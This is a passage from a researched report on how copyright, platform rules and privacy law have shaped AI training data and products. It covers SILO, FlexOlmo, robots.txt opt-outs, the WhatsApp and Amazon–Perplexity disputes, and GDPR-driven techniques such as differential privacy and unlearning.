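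The guarantee fails if copies of a work end up in both halves of the training data, so it relies on removing duplicates, which is hardest for famous books. More fundamentally, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable word-for-word copying. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren et al., 2023) argues that limiting a work's influence can also suppress lawful uses, because copyright law lets people borrow ideas and sometimes quote. Near access-freeness is therefore more useful as an engineering target than as a test of infringement.

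### SILO: keeping risky text outside the weights

Another approach is to keep protected text out of the weights and let the model look it up. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, designed a system for this explicitly to manage legal risk. It works in four steps:

- The team collected 228 billion tokens of low-risk text, including public domain works and openly licensed code, and trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on different parts of it.
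- It put riskier text, such as news and copyrighted books, in a separate store. For each token, the store holds a numerical summary of the words before it and a record of the token itself.
- When the model has to predict the next token, the system finds the places in the store where the preceding words were most similar and notes which token followed.
- It blends the model's own prediction with the one from the store, in fixed proportions.

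If the model gives the word "Azkaban" a 1 percent chance of coming next, the store gives it 80 percent, and the system weights the two equally, the blended probability is 40.5 percent.

Min and colleagues compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on The Pile, which includes Books3. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones.

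| Test text | SILO without store | SILO with store | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books3 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the store closed about 90 percent of the gap for a model trained on 99.6 billion of the 228 billion tokens, leaving out text whose licence requires credit. On books, it closed only 28 percent. The comparison somewhat favoured SILO, because each test gave it a store of the same kind of text while Pythia had none, and Pythia did even better when it had its own store.

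The removal test used the seven Harry Potter books. It measured how well SILO predicted each book when the store held the other six, and again when it held none of the seven. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the model with no store. Unlike ordinary training, SILO guarantees that a work deleted from the store no longer affects predictions, and it can show which stored passage influenced a given word.

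SILO mostly shifts the legal risk rather than removing it. The store contains plain copies of protected text, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may still need permission to use them and that the system can copy from them. They expected the ability to remove texts and credit sources to strengthen a fair use defence in the United States. In Europe, Szpunar's advice about chatbots that fetch news articles suggests that looking text up may be riskier than training on it. The design is also considerably slower than an ordinary model, and the gap widens as the store grows.

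### FlexOlmo: experts that owners can withdraw

FlexOlmo puts the protected material back into the weights, but in separate blocks. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, most of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, built it for owners who will not hand over their data. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A component called the router chooses them. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo's are trained apart:

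- The team first trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text and gives every data owner a copy.
- Each owner adds a second expert, which starts as a duplicate of the public one, and trains it on private data. Everything inherited from the public model stays frozen, so each new expert learns to work alongside the same partner.
- The owner also trains a short list of numbers that represents the kind of text the expert is good at, starting from an average over the owner's documents.
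- The owners send back their experts and these lists, but no documents. Stacked together, the lists form the router, which compares each token with every list and picks the closest matches.

An owner can withdraw by having the expert and its list deleted, without anyone retraining the rest of the model. Removing the news expert lowered scores on news writing but barely changed scores on unrelated tasks.

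The full model had eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active at a time. It averaged 52.4 over ten groups of tests and a news-writing test, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. This is a gain of about 24 percent, although Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41 percent. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5.

A smaller version with four experts, whose training data was kept separate, scored 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing, and 51.5 when it was trained on all the data with twice the computing. Separate training therefore lost little or no performance for a given computing budget.

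FlexOlmo still retains some memorised text while an expert is in place. In a test on 10,000 mathematical documents, its developers recovered 1.6 percent from a model trained directly on them, 0.7 percent from FlexOlmo and 0.1 percent from a model not trained on them. For sensitive data, they recommend training with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result.

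FlexOlmo has three weaknesses as a response to copyright law. The team simulated its private datasets, mostly from material already online, so the experiment did not show that real publishers would take part. The public model at its centre was trained on ordinary web pages, many of them under copyright, and there is no way to switch that data off. FlexOlmo can also remove only whole datasets, whereas SILO can remove a single book.

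No leading commercial developer has disclosed using either design. Many use mixtures of experts to save computing, but they train the experts jointly on all the data, so no expert corresponds to one owner's data. Many chatbots also search the web, but their underlying models have already been trained on text of uncertain legal status. After *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, American developers have little legal reason to give up that text. If the Munich court's view of memorisation survives on appeal, removable parts would become more attractive. They may also help with safety, for example by keeping dangerous knowledge separate from the rest of a model.

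### Udio's closed service

The clearest change to a product came from a settlement. Universal, Sony and Warner sued the song generator Udio in June 2024. On October 29, 2025, Universal settled with Udio and announced that the two companies would launch a subscription service in 2026, using a model trained on licensed music. Customers could make, remix and stream songs within the service but not take them elsewhere.

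Udio immediately applied the restriction to its existing product by switching off downloads. Customers who had paid to make songs objected, and the company reopened downloads for 48 hours so they could save their earlier work. Warner settled with Udio in November. Udio had still not launched the new service in January 2026, when it signed a licence with Merlin, which represents independent labels.

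Universal's agreement with Udio covers both what the future model is trained on and where its songs can be distributed. Songs that stay inside Udio cannot compete with Universal's recordings on Spotify. Judge Chhabria called the harm from this kind of competition market dilution. A filter against copied lyrics or melodies would not have prevented it.

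## How have the rules of websites and platforms changed data supply and AI products?

A website's owner can block AI developers' crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, even where a court allows training on those pages. Many owners have done so since 2023, and some large platforms now charge for access. Private rules also affect finished products by determining, for example, which AI assistants people can use inside WhatsApp and whether a shopping agent may use Amazon.

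### How a robots.txt file works

Robots.txt is a short text file at the root of a website. Each entry names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. For example, a site owner can use the lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" to ask OpenAI to keep its training crawler off every page. The convention dates from the mid-1990s and helped keep search engines from overloading servers.

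A robots.txt file is only a request, and an operator can program a crawler to ignore it or to give a false name. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) notes that robots.txt is not legally enforceable, although all the major search engines respect it. In December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass when he rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's argument that OpenAI had broken a digital lock by ignoring it.

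Robots.txt is also a crude way for site owners to express a preference about AI. Each entry applies to a crawler rather than to a use, so an owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data depends on the company running a separate crawler for each. The file also has no effect on copies of the owner's articles on other sites.

### How EU law gives opt-outs force

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner opts out. For online works, Article 4(3) requires the opt-out to be machine-readable. A developer who copies a work despite an opt-out can't rely on the exception and needs the owner's permission, so a line in a site's robots.txt file can determine whether copying is lawful in the EU. If courts decide that the exception doesn't cover AI training, developers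 will need permission whether or not the owner has opted out.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. One of its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, extends this to models trained outside the EU and sold inside it. A developer that wants European customers may therefore be unable to avoid this requirement by training abroad.

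A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, according to the digital policy group Open Future (2026). They also promise to respect other machine-readable protocols that come out of standards bodies or an agreed EU process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

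What counts as machine-readable is less clear. In *Kneschke v. LAION*, a photographer sued a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while building a dataset. The picture agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. The Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION in December 2025. As Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* explains, the court required an opt-out that software can act on in practice. The judges assessed this by the technology available in 2021, so the ruling may not protect a developer today, when a language model can read legal terms.

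Efforts to agree on something better than robots.txt have gone slowly. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, tried to define a common vocabulary for stating preferences about how AI uses content. By December 2025 its draft contained only two terms, and members had agreed on neither. The European Commission then consulted on a list of acceptable opt-out protocols, which it planned to review at least every two years, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*.

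### How much of the web has closed

Longpre and colleagues carried out the first large audit of these restrictions. They studied 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources of text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The team used the Internet Archive to recover monthly versions of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

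Almost all of the change came between mid-2023 and April 2024. Over that period, the share of tokens in the three datasets that robots.txt files fully restricted rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. Among the largest and best-maintained sources in C4, it reached at least 28 percent. The share rose fastest for news sites, from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling on 45 percent of C4, but most crawlers do not read them.

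These figures overstate what any one developer lost. The audit counted a domain as closed if it fully blocked at least one of seven organisations, including Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free copies of the web supply most public training datasets. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9 percent of the tokens blocked OpenAI, compared with 13.3 percent for Anthropic and 4.1 percent for Meta. Site owners blocked the best-known company most, which gave an advantage to developers they had not heard of.

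The timing suggests that EU law did not start the wave of opt-outs. The directive had been in place since 2019, but restrictions rose sharply only after OpenAI and Google published the names of their AI crawlers in August and September 2023. ChatGPT had given website owners a reason to block such crawlers a few months earlier, and with the published names they could block them specifically.

Later measurements use different samples, so they can't simply extend the 2024 series.

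| Measurement | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | All of C4, by tokens | About 5% closed by robots.txt |
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | C4's largest sources, by tokens | At least 28% closed by robots.txt |
| Fan and colleagues, January 2025 | FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, by tokens | 8% closed by robots.txt |
| IPTC, 2026 | About 500 publishers, by site | 38% block OpenAI's training crawler; 51% block no AI crawler |

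Longpre and colleagues had forecast that another 2 to 4 percent of tokens would close by April 2025, bringing the total to roughly 7 to 11 percent. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 percent, which is consistent with this forecast, although it comes from another dataset.

The 2026 figures come from *AI preferences and opt-out signals* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. By then publishers had stopped singling out OpenAI. About 38 percent blocked its training crawler, 37.5 percent blocked Anthropic's, and 41 percent blocked Common Crawl's, but only 13 percent blocked DeepSeek's. Publishers still rely on robots.txt, and just 4 percent of the sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler also had the special file designed for opt-outs under EU law. The survey doesn't count publishers who block crawlers with a firewall rather than robots.txt.

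### What a model loses when its developer respects opt-outs

Fan and colleagues, at two Swiss universities, measured the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on all sites and one trained only on sites that allow crawling. They took the FineWeb-Edu dataset and removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked at least one crawler on their list of AI bots in January 2025. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with and without this filtering and with no other differences.

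On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the filtered and unfiltered models performed effectively the same, averaging 42.8 and 42.5 percent. When the team also removed 1,158 news sites, to test the effect of the whole news industry opting out, the average was 42.6 percent. However, the filtered model did worse on two kinds of factual question: those based on tables and lists, and those containing false claims designed to mislead a model.

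The gap is small partly because other sites republish articles from sites that opt out. Before filtering, 0.354 percent of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article. Removing every site that had opted out, including the newspaper's own, reduced this only to 0.267 percent. A model can therefore learn much of the news from sites that permit crawling, and a publisher that opts out protects its own site but not the copies of its articles on those sites.

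Biomedical knowledge, by contrast, improved slightly with data from sites that had opted out. The researchers took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without documents from medical sites that had opted out. Adding those documents raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and its score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. A similar experiment with far less training found no gain on PubMedQA, so the extra material may help only once a model has learned the basics.

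These are small effects in small models. A larger model can store more rare facts and might lose more when specialist publishers opt out, but Fan and colleagues leave that question open. Filtering also slightly reduced memorisation. When the researchers gave the models the openings of New York Times articles, the longest passage copied by the model trained on filtered data was about 8 percent shorter on average. That model also answered 27.5 percent of factual questions about the articles correctly, compared with 28.9 percent for the unfiltered model.

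### Apertus

Some of the same researchers helped build Apertus, a model that a group of Swiss public institutions released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers applied opt-outs retroactively. Common Crawl respects robots.txt when it visits a site but keeps the pages it collected earlier. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in August 2023, its articles from 2019 stay in the older collections and in every dataset made from them. The Apertus team checked sites' robots.txt files as of January 2025 and deleted pages from sites that had since opted out, even if Common Crawl had lawfully collected them years before.

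According to the Apertus project's technical report, respecting opt-outs removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages. The team still had enough text to train both models on 15 trillion tokens. Apertus is therefore good evidence that a public project can respect opt-outs at scale, but weaker evidence about how doing so affects performance, because nobody trained a comparable 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered text.

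Few commercial developers have a comparable reason to go back through old data. Companies that crawled widely before 2023 hold pages that a newcomer can no longer collect, so opt-outs that apply only to future crawling favour established firms. The Common Pile avoids the problem by relying on open licences, but it leaves out far more of the web.

### Charging for access

Reddit and X used to let outside programs read their posts cheaply or for free through a software interface (API). X ended free access in February 2023 and banned scraping without its written consent that September. In 2025 it also barred developers from training large models on posts obtained through the API, though its parent company, xAI, could still train its chatbot, Grok, on X posts.

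Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for access to its data, and its chief executive said the company did not need to give that data to some of the world's largest companies for free. In mid-2024 it changed its robots.txt file to disallow most crawlers that had no agreement with it. By then it had licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI. The new rules therefore reduced the number of developers who could lawfully get Reddit's posts, but did not remove the posts from AI training.

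Enforcing such rules in court is harder because users own the copyright in what they post. Platforms therefore usually sue for breach of contract, as Reddit did against Anthropic in June 2025. X had already tried this against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, but Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed its complaint in May 2024. He reasoned that X was trying to use its terms to create a private copyright system over other people's posts.

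Websites can use technical barriers to block AI crawlers without going to court. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. The default matters because many owners never change it. Unlike robots.txt, Cloudflare's system can stop a crawler from loading a page.

Cloudflare also began testing a way for sites to charge crawlers. When a crawler asks for a page, the server replies with a price and a standard code meaning "payment required". The crawler's operator can then have it repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site. As a rough illustration, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens at 1,000 tokens a page would take 15 billion pages. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $15 million. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but a volunteer group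 like EleutherAI could not.

All these systems depend on websites being able to identify who is requesting their pages. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, had evaded blocks with a crawler disguised as a Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this and argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web to build a dataset. Cloudflare has since promoted a system in which crawlers sign their requests with a cryptographic key, which is much harder to fake than the name a crawler gives itself.

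### App stores and WhatsApp

Most people use AI assistants on their phones, so developers have to accept Apple's and Google's terms. Since early 2024, Google has required Android apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output in the app. In November 2025, Apple changed its rules to state explicitly that an app must disclose when it shares personal data with outside AI companies and get the user's permission first. An app that runs its model on the phone avoids that step, so the rule gives developers a modest reason to use small local models. Neither company bans rival chatbots, and ChatGPT has been among the most downloaded apps in both stores.

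In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the interface that businesses use to connect their software to WhatsApp. A shop could still run a customer-service bot, but companies whose main product was a general-purpose assistant had to leave by mid-January 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their chatbots and directed users to their own apps. Smaller companies such as Luzia and Zapia had more to lose because they had built their assistants largely around WhatsApp.

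Competition authorities intervened quickly. In December 2025, the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the WhatsApp terms that banned rival assistants (*A576*, 2025). Meta readmitted the assistants in the EU in March 2026, but for a fee. The European Commission described the fee as equivalent in practice to the earlier ban (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026), and on June 9 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days.

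Meta objected that the EU's order to restore rival AI chatbots' access to WhatsApp would require it to give some of the world's largest companies a service that other businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It also argued that the chatbots put technical pressure on WhatsApp, but the Commission rejected that argument (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May.

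Brazil's competition authority, CADE, similarly ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to chatbots. In April 2026, it upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day because Meta had started charging chatbot providers for messages. Where no regulator has intervened, Meta can still decide which assistants are available on WhatsApp.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The dispute over Perplexity's browser, Comet, concerns agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A Comet user can ask the browser's built-in assistant to find and buy something on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon, which sells its own AI shopping tools, told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome.

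Amazon and Perplexity disagreed mainly about whether Comet's assistant should identify itself. A browser normally sends each site a "user-agent string", a line of text identifying the software making the request. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to include this information. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

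Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). She relied on an earlier case in which Facebook stopped a company from sending messages through Facebook users' accounts.

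The appeals court put that order on hold and then cancelled it on August 4. In the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The customer was the person accessing Amazon's computers, and Perplexity's servers never contacted those computers. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case now returns to Judge Chesney.

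In Amazon's case over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the Ninth Circuit ruled only on that product and the evidence so far. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable if it controlled the assistant more closely, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. For instance, Amazon could require customers to use only agents that identify themselves, and close the accounts of those who don't comply. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore reads too much into the decision by concluding that shops and publishers now face "agent traffic no statute lets them bar".

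The ruling may influence how companies build agents. The court's reasoning depended on Comet running on the user's own computer. Some other agents use a browser on the developer's servers, which contact the shop directly, so their developers have a weaker claim that only the user gained access. A company worried about anti-hacking law therefore has a reason to run its agent on the user's computer.

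The court did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. For now, any shop can easily exclude an agent that does. The developer in this case, whose agent passes for an ordinary browser, has so far avoided an injunction.

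## How has privacy law changed training and deployment?

Privacy law protects the people a text describes, whoever owns the text. A developer with a licence for a forum's archive may therefore still lack a lawful basis for training on the posts. Economists have studied the EU's GDPR most closely, because they can compare companies' behaviour before and after it took effect in May 2018. They have found a small shift towards AI methods that need less data. Regulators have affected products more visibly, delaying launches in Europe and, in the United States, making some companies delete models.

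### AI patents after the GDPR

In *Data-Biased Innovation* (2024), Frey, Presidente and Andres studied AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. They classed deep learning as data-intensive. The methods they classed as data-saving included rule-based systems, synthetic data and transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another.

After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones. EU-based firms accounted for most of the change. For these firms, Gaskell's *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* quotes a rise of 1.6 percentage points in data-saving patents and a fall of 1.5 points in data-intensive ones. Their total AI patents also fell, by 1.1 percent according to *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 research review by Martin and von Grafenstein.

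The theory of induced innovation predicts this kind of shift when a law makes an input more expensive. But the effect was weak compared with the strong worldwide trend towards data-intensive methods throughout the 2010s. Rule-based systems are among the oldest kinds of AI, so part of the European shift may come from firms keeping older methods rather than inventing new ones. The data ends in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it is little evidence about chatbots.

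*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) found that EU countries produced fewer AI patents than they would have without the GDPR. The study used 559,962 US patents from 48 countries, covering 2000 to 2019. The Bay Area Council, a Californian business group, puts the shortfall at 10.8 percent in *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*. That figure is hard to attribute to the GDPR because Yoon and colleagues start counting in 2011, when the EU's privacy watchdog called for reform, and the EU did not adopt the law until 2016. Deep learning took off in 2012, so their estimate would also include anything else that held European inventors back during that boom.

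In a student thesis, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, Rydfors compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no statistically significant change in the number of AI patents or in the share of data-saving ones. With only five countries, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Frey and colleagues measured. Israel is also a poor comparison because its privacy law is about as strict as the GDPR, which is why Yoon and colleagues left it out of their study.

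Patents are a rough measure of AI research. Four methods of identifying AI patents agree on only 1.37 percent of them, and their estimates of AI's share of all US patents in 2019 range from 3 to 17 percent. Counting patents also gives trivial and important ones equal weight. According to *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), China files the most AI patents, but later inventors cite American ones more. Patent counts leave out the training methods that many companies publish as papers or keep secret.

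### Data storage and computing

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing company to compare firms operating only in the EU with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than the comparison implied they would have without it. Their use still grew, but more slowly.

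Demirer and colleagues then estimated that the GDPR had the same effect on firms' behaviour as a 22 percent rise in the cost of data. That figure comes from the February 2026 revision of their paper, and an earlier version put it at 20 percent. They also found that firms cannot easily replace data with computing. If data becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to computing, a firm cuts its ratio of data to computing by only 3 to 4 percent, and mostly uses less of both. Firms spend much more on computing than on data, so the GDPR raised their total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

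Martin and von Grafenstein reject the 20 percent estimate. They point out that the GDPR regulates all processing of personal data, including computing, so it should not make storage in particular more expensive. The largest drop was among manufacturers, who probably use less personal data than software firms. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated, which could explain much of the gap. The last objection is serious because Demirer and colleagues attribute to the GDPR any changes they cannot explain by cloud prices or by how easily firms swap data for computing.

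The study also excludes multinationals, which include the largest AI developers. Among the firms it covers, larger and more compute-intensive ones had smaller cost increases. If that pattern holds for AI companies, the GDPR made data only slightly more expensive for the developers of the biggest models.

Complying with the GDPR may have helped some companies adopt AI. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of 11 large American financial companies, in which those with more European business later invested more in machine learning. The GDPR had made them identify and organize their data, which AI projects also require. Eleven large companies are weak evidence, however. In a 2024 survey by the trade association Bitkom, 52 percent of the German firms surveyed said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI.

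### Federated learning

Engineers have several techniques for learning from personal data without collecting or exposing it. Most are older than the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed in January 2012 and the EU adopted in April 2016.

| Technique | First described | Could the GDPR have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 1965 | No |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | No |
| Machine unlearning | 2015 | Possibly, during the negotiations |
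| Federated learning | February 2016 | Possibly, but its inventors cited a US report |

Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning to train a model on data that stays on people's phones. A server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its own data and returns only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes, giving more influence to phones with more data, and repeats the process with another group.

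Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and would change one weight by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3, respectively. The server changes it by 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3, or +0.17.

McMahan and colleagues presented federated learning as a form of data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only what it needs, which they took from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. Google used the method in its phone keyboard in 2017, a year before the GDPR began to apply.

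Keeping the data on the phone does not fully protect it. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images and text from the model updates a device sends back, so developers often combine federated learning with encryption or added noise. Federated learning is also of little use for pretraining a chatbot, since most pretraining text comes from the public web rather than phones.

### Differential privacy

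In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave an exact formula for differential privacy's limit on one person's influence. A randomised computation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can infer from the result about whether a particular person was in the data. At ε = 0, the result would not depend on the data at all, so it would be useless.

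The simplest example is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner devised for embarrassing survey questions. Suppose a company wants to know on how many of 10,000 phones a certain phrase has been typed. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

If the phrase has been typed on a phone, the phone reports "yes" with probability 3/4; otherwise, it does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A single "yes" doesn't prove that the phrase was typed, because the coin tosses may have come up tails and then heads.

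The company can still estimate the total. If nobody had typed the phrase, about 2,500 phones would send a "yes" by chance, and each person who has typed it adds half a "yes" on average. If 3,000 phones send a "yes", the estimate is (3,000 − 2,500) ÷ 0.5, or 1,000 people. The coin tosses give this estimate a typical error of about 87 people. The company can therefore clearly detect a phrase that 1,000 people use, but can't distinguish one that 20 people use from chance.

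Developers can also train a model with differential privacy. In a method that Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, the developer limits how far each training example can move the weights and then adds random noise. This makes the model weaker. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained entirely this way, and judged it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The loss of quality is probably why developers rarely use the method for large general-purpose models.

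### Apple's synthetic emails

In 2025 Apple described how it uses differential privacy to improve features such as email summaries without collecting anyone's emails:

- A language model writes a large set of synthetic emails on many topics. One example is an invitation to play tennis at 11:30 the next day.
- Apple turns each synthetic email into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as its language, topic and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
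- Each device picks a few of its owner's recent emails, computes their embeddings, and finds the synthetic email that is closest to them.
- The device sends back a noisy vote for that synthetic email. Apple can count the votes across all devices but cannot tell how any one device really voted.
- Apple keeps the emails with the most votes. It can use them to train or test its models, or write variations, such as soccer instead of tennis, and run another round.

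The noise works much as in the phrase example. For short prompts to its emoji generator, Apple sets the noise level so that hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. For emails, devices can only choose among the messages Apple has generated, so a common kind of email that resembles none of them would be hard to find.

The GDPR probably did not make Apple do this. Apple presents privacy as its own principle and cites no law. It announced its first use of differential privacy on iPhones in 2016, and the GDPR does not require any particular technique. Many of Apple's competitors operate under the same law and train on users' conversations unless the user objects. Privacy also helps Apple sell phones, so commercial choice is the better explanation. The law may still have made that choice more attractive, since a company that never collects emails does not have to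 secure them or answer requests to erase them.

The legal motive is more explicit in work at IBM. ITPro's *IBM unveils world-first machine learning training method for GDPR-compliance* describes a technique that reduces the amount of personal data a model needs for accurate predictions. IBM's researchers said they developed it because the GDPR requires organisations to minimise their use of personal data. One way to meet this requirement is to replace a person's exact age with a range wherever that does not make the predictions worse.

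### Unlearning and the duty to erase

When someone asks for erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, a company can easily delete a record from a database. But training spreads each document's influence over billions of weights, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without the document. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result with less computation.

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. Their reasons for the work included protecting privacy and removing false data planted by attackers. A year earlier, the EU's highest court had ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain results about them, so European privacy law already mattered to engineers. Later researchers tied their work on unlearning directly to the GDPR.

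In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, citing the law, proposed dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. The models then vote on every answer. If the data is split into 20 equal parts, erasing one record requires retraining only one model, on 5 percent of the data. But each model learns from less data, which can make the answers worse, and a large language model would be very expensive to build this way. FlexOlmo, the model with removable experts, applies a similar idea to whole datasets.

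Most methods for making a language model forget text adjust its finished weights instead. The developer trains the model to do badly on that text while keeping its performance on everything else. This often hides the information without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models treated with several such methods retained 21 percent of the targeted knowledge on average. When they compressed the weights to four bits each, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 percent.

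Regulators disagree about whether the duty to erase applies to weights. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view, advising that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data from it is insignificant. The Munich and London courts later disagreed over much the same question in copyright law. So far the duty to erase has prompted much research on unlearning, but there is little public evidence that developers use the technique on their main models to answer individual requests.

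### Italy and ChatGPT

Regulators have changed products faster than they have changed models. In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting it in bulk to train models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy until April 28.

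To return to Italy, OpenAI explained its training more fully, added an age check, and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data. A few days earlier, it had let users everywhere switch off their chat history, which kept new conversations out of training. The timing suggests that the Italian order hastened this change, though business customers with confidential material also had reasons to want it. OpenAI told the Garante that it lacked the technical means to correct false statements about people but would let them ask for deletion. None of these steps required OpenAI to retrain the model.

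### Meta's pause

In June 2024 Meta postponed a plan to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, asked it to. The privacy group noyb had filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta's AI assistant did not reach the EU until March 2025, with fewer features than elsewhere.

The dispute was about whether Meta needed users' consent. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal basis under the GDPR that lets a company use personal data without asking if its purpose outweighs the effect on the people concerned. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepted that AI developers could sometimes use this basis. Meta then announced that it would go ahead, notifying users and giving them a simpler objection form. A Cologne court refused a consumer group's request for an injunction,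 and training on the posts began in late May 2025.

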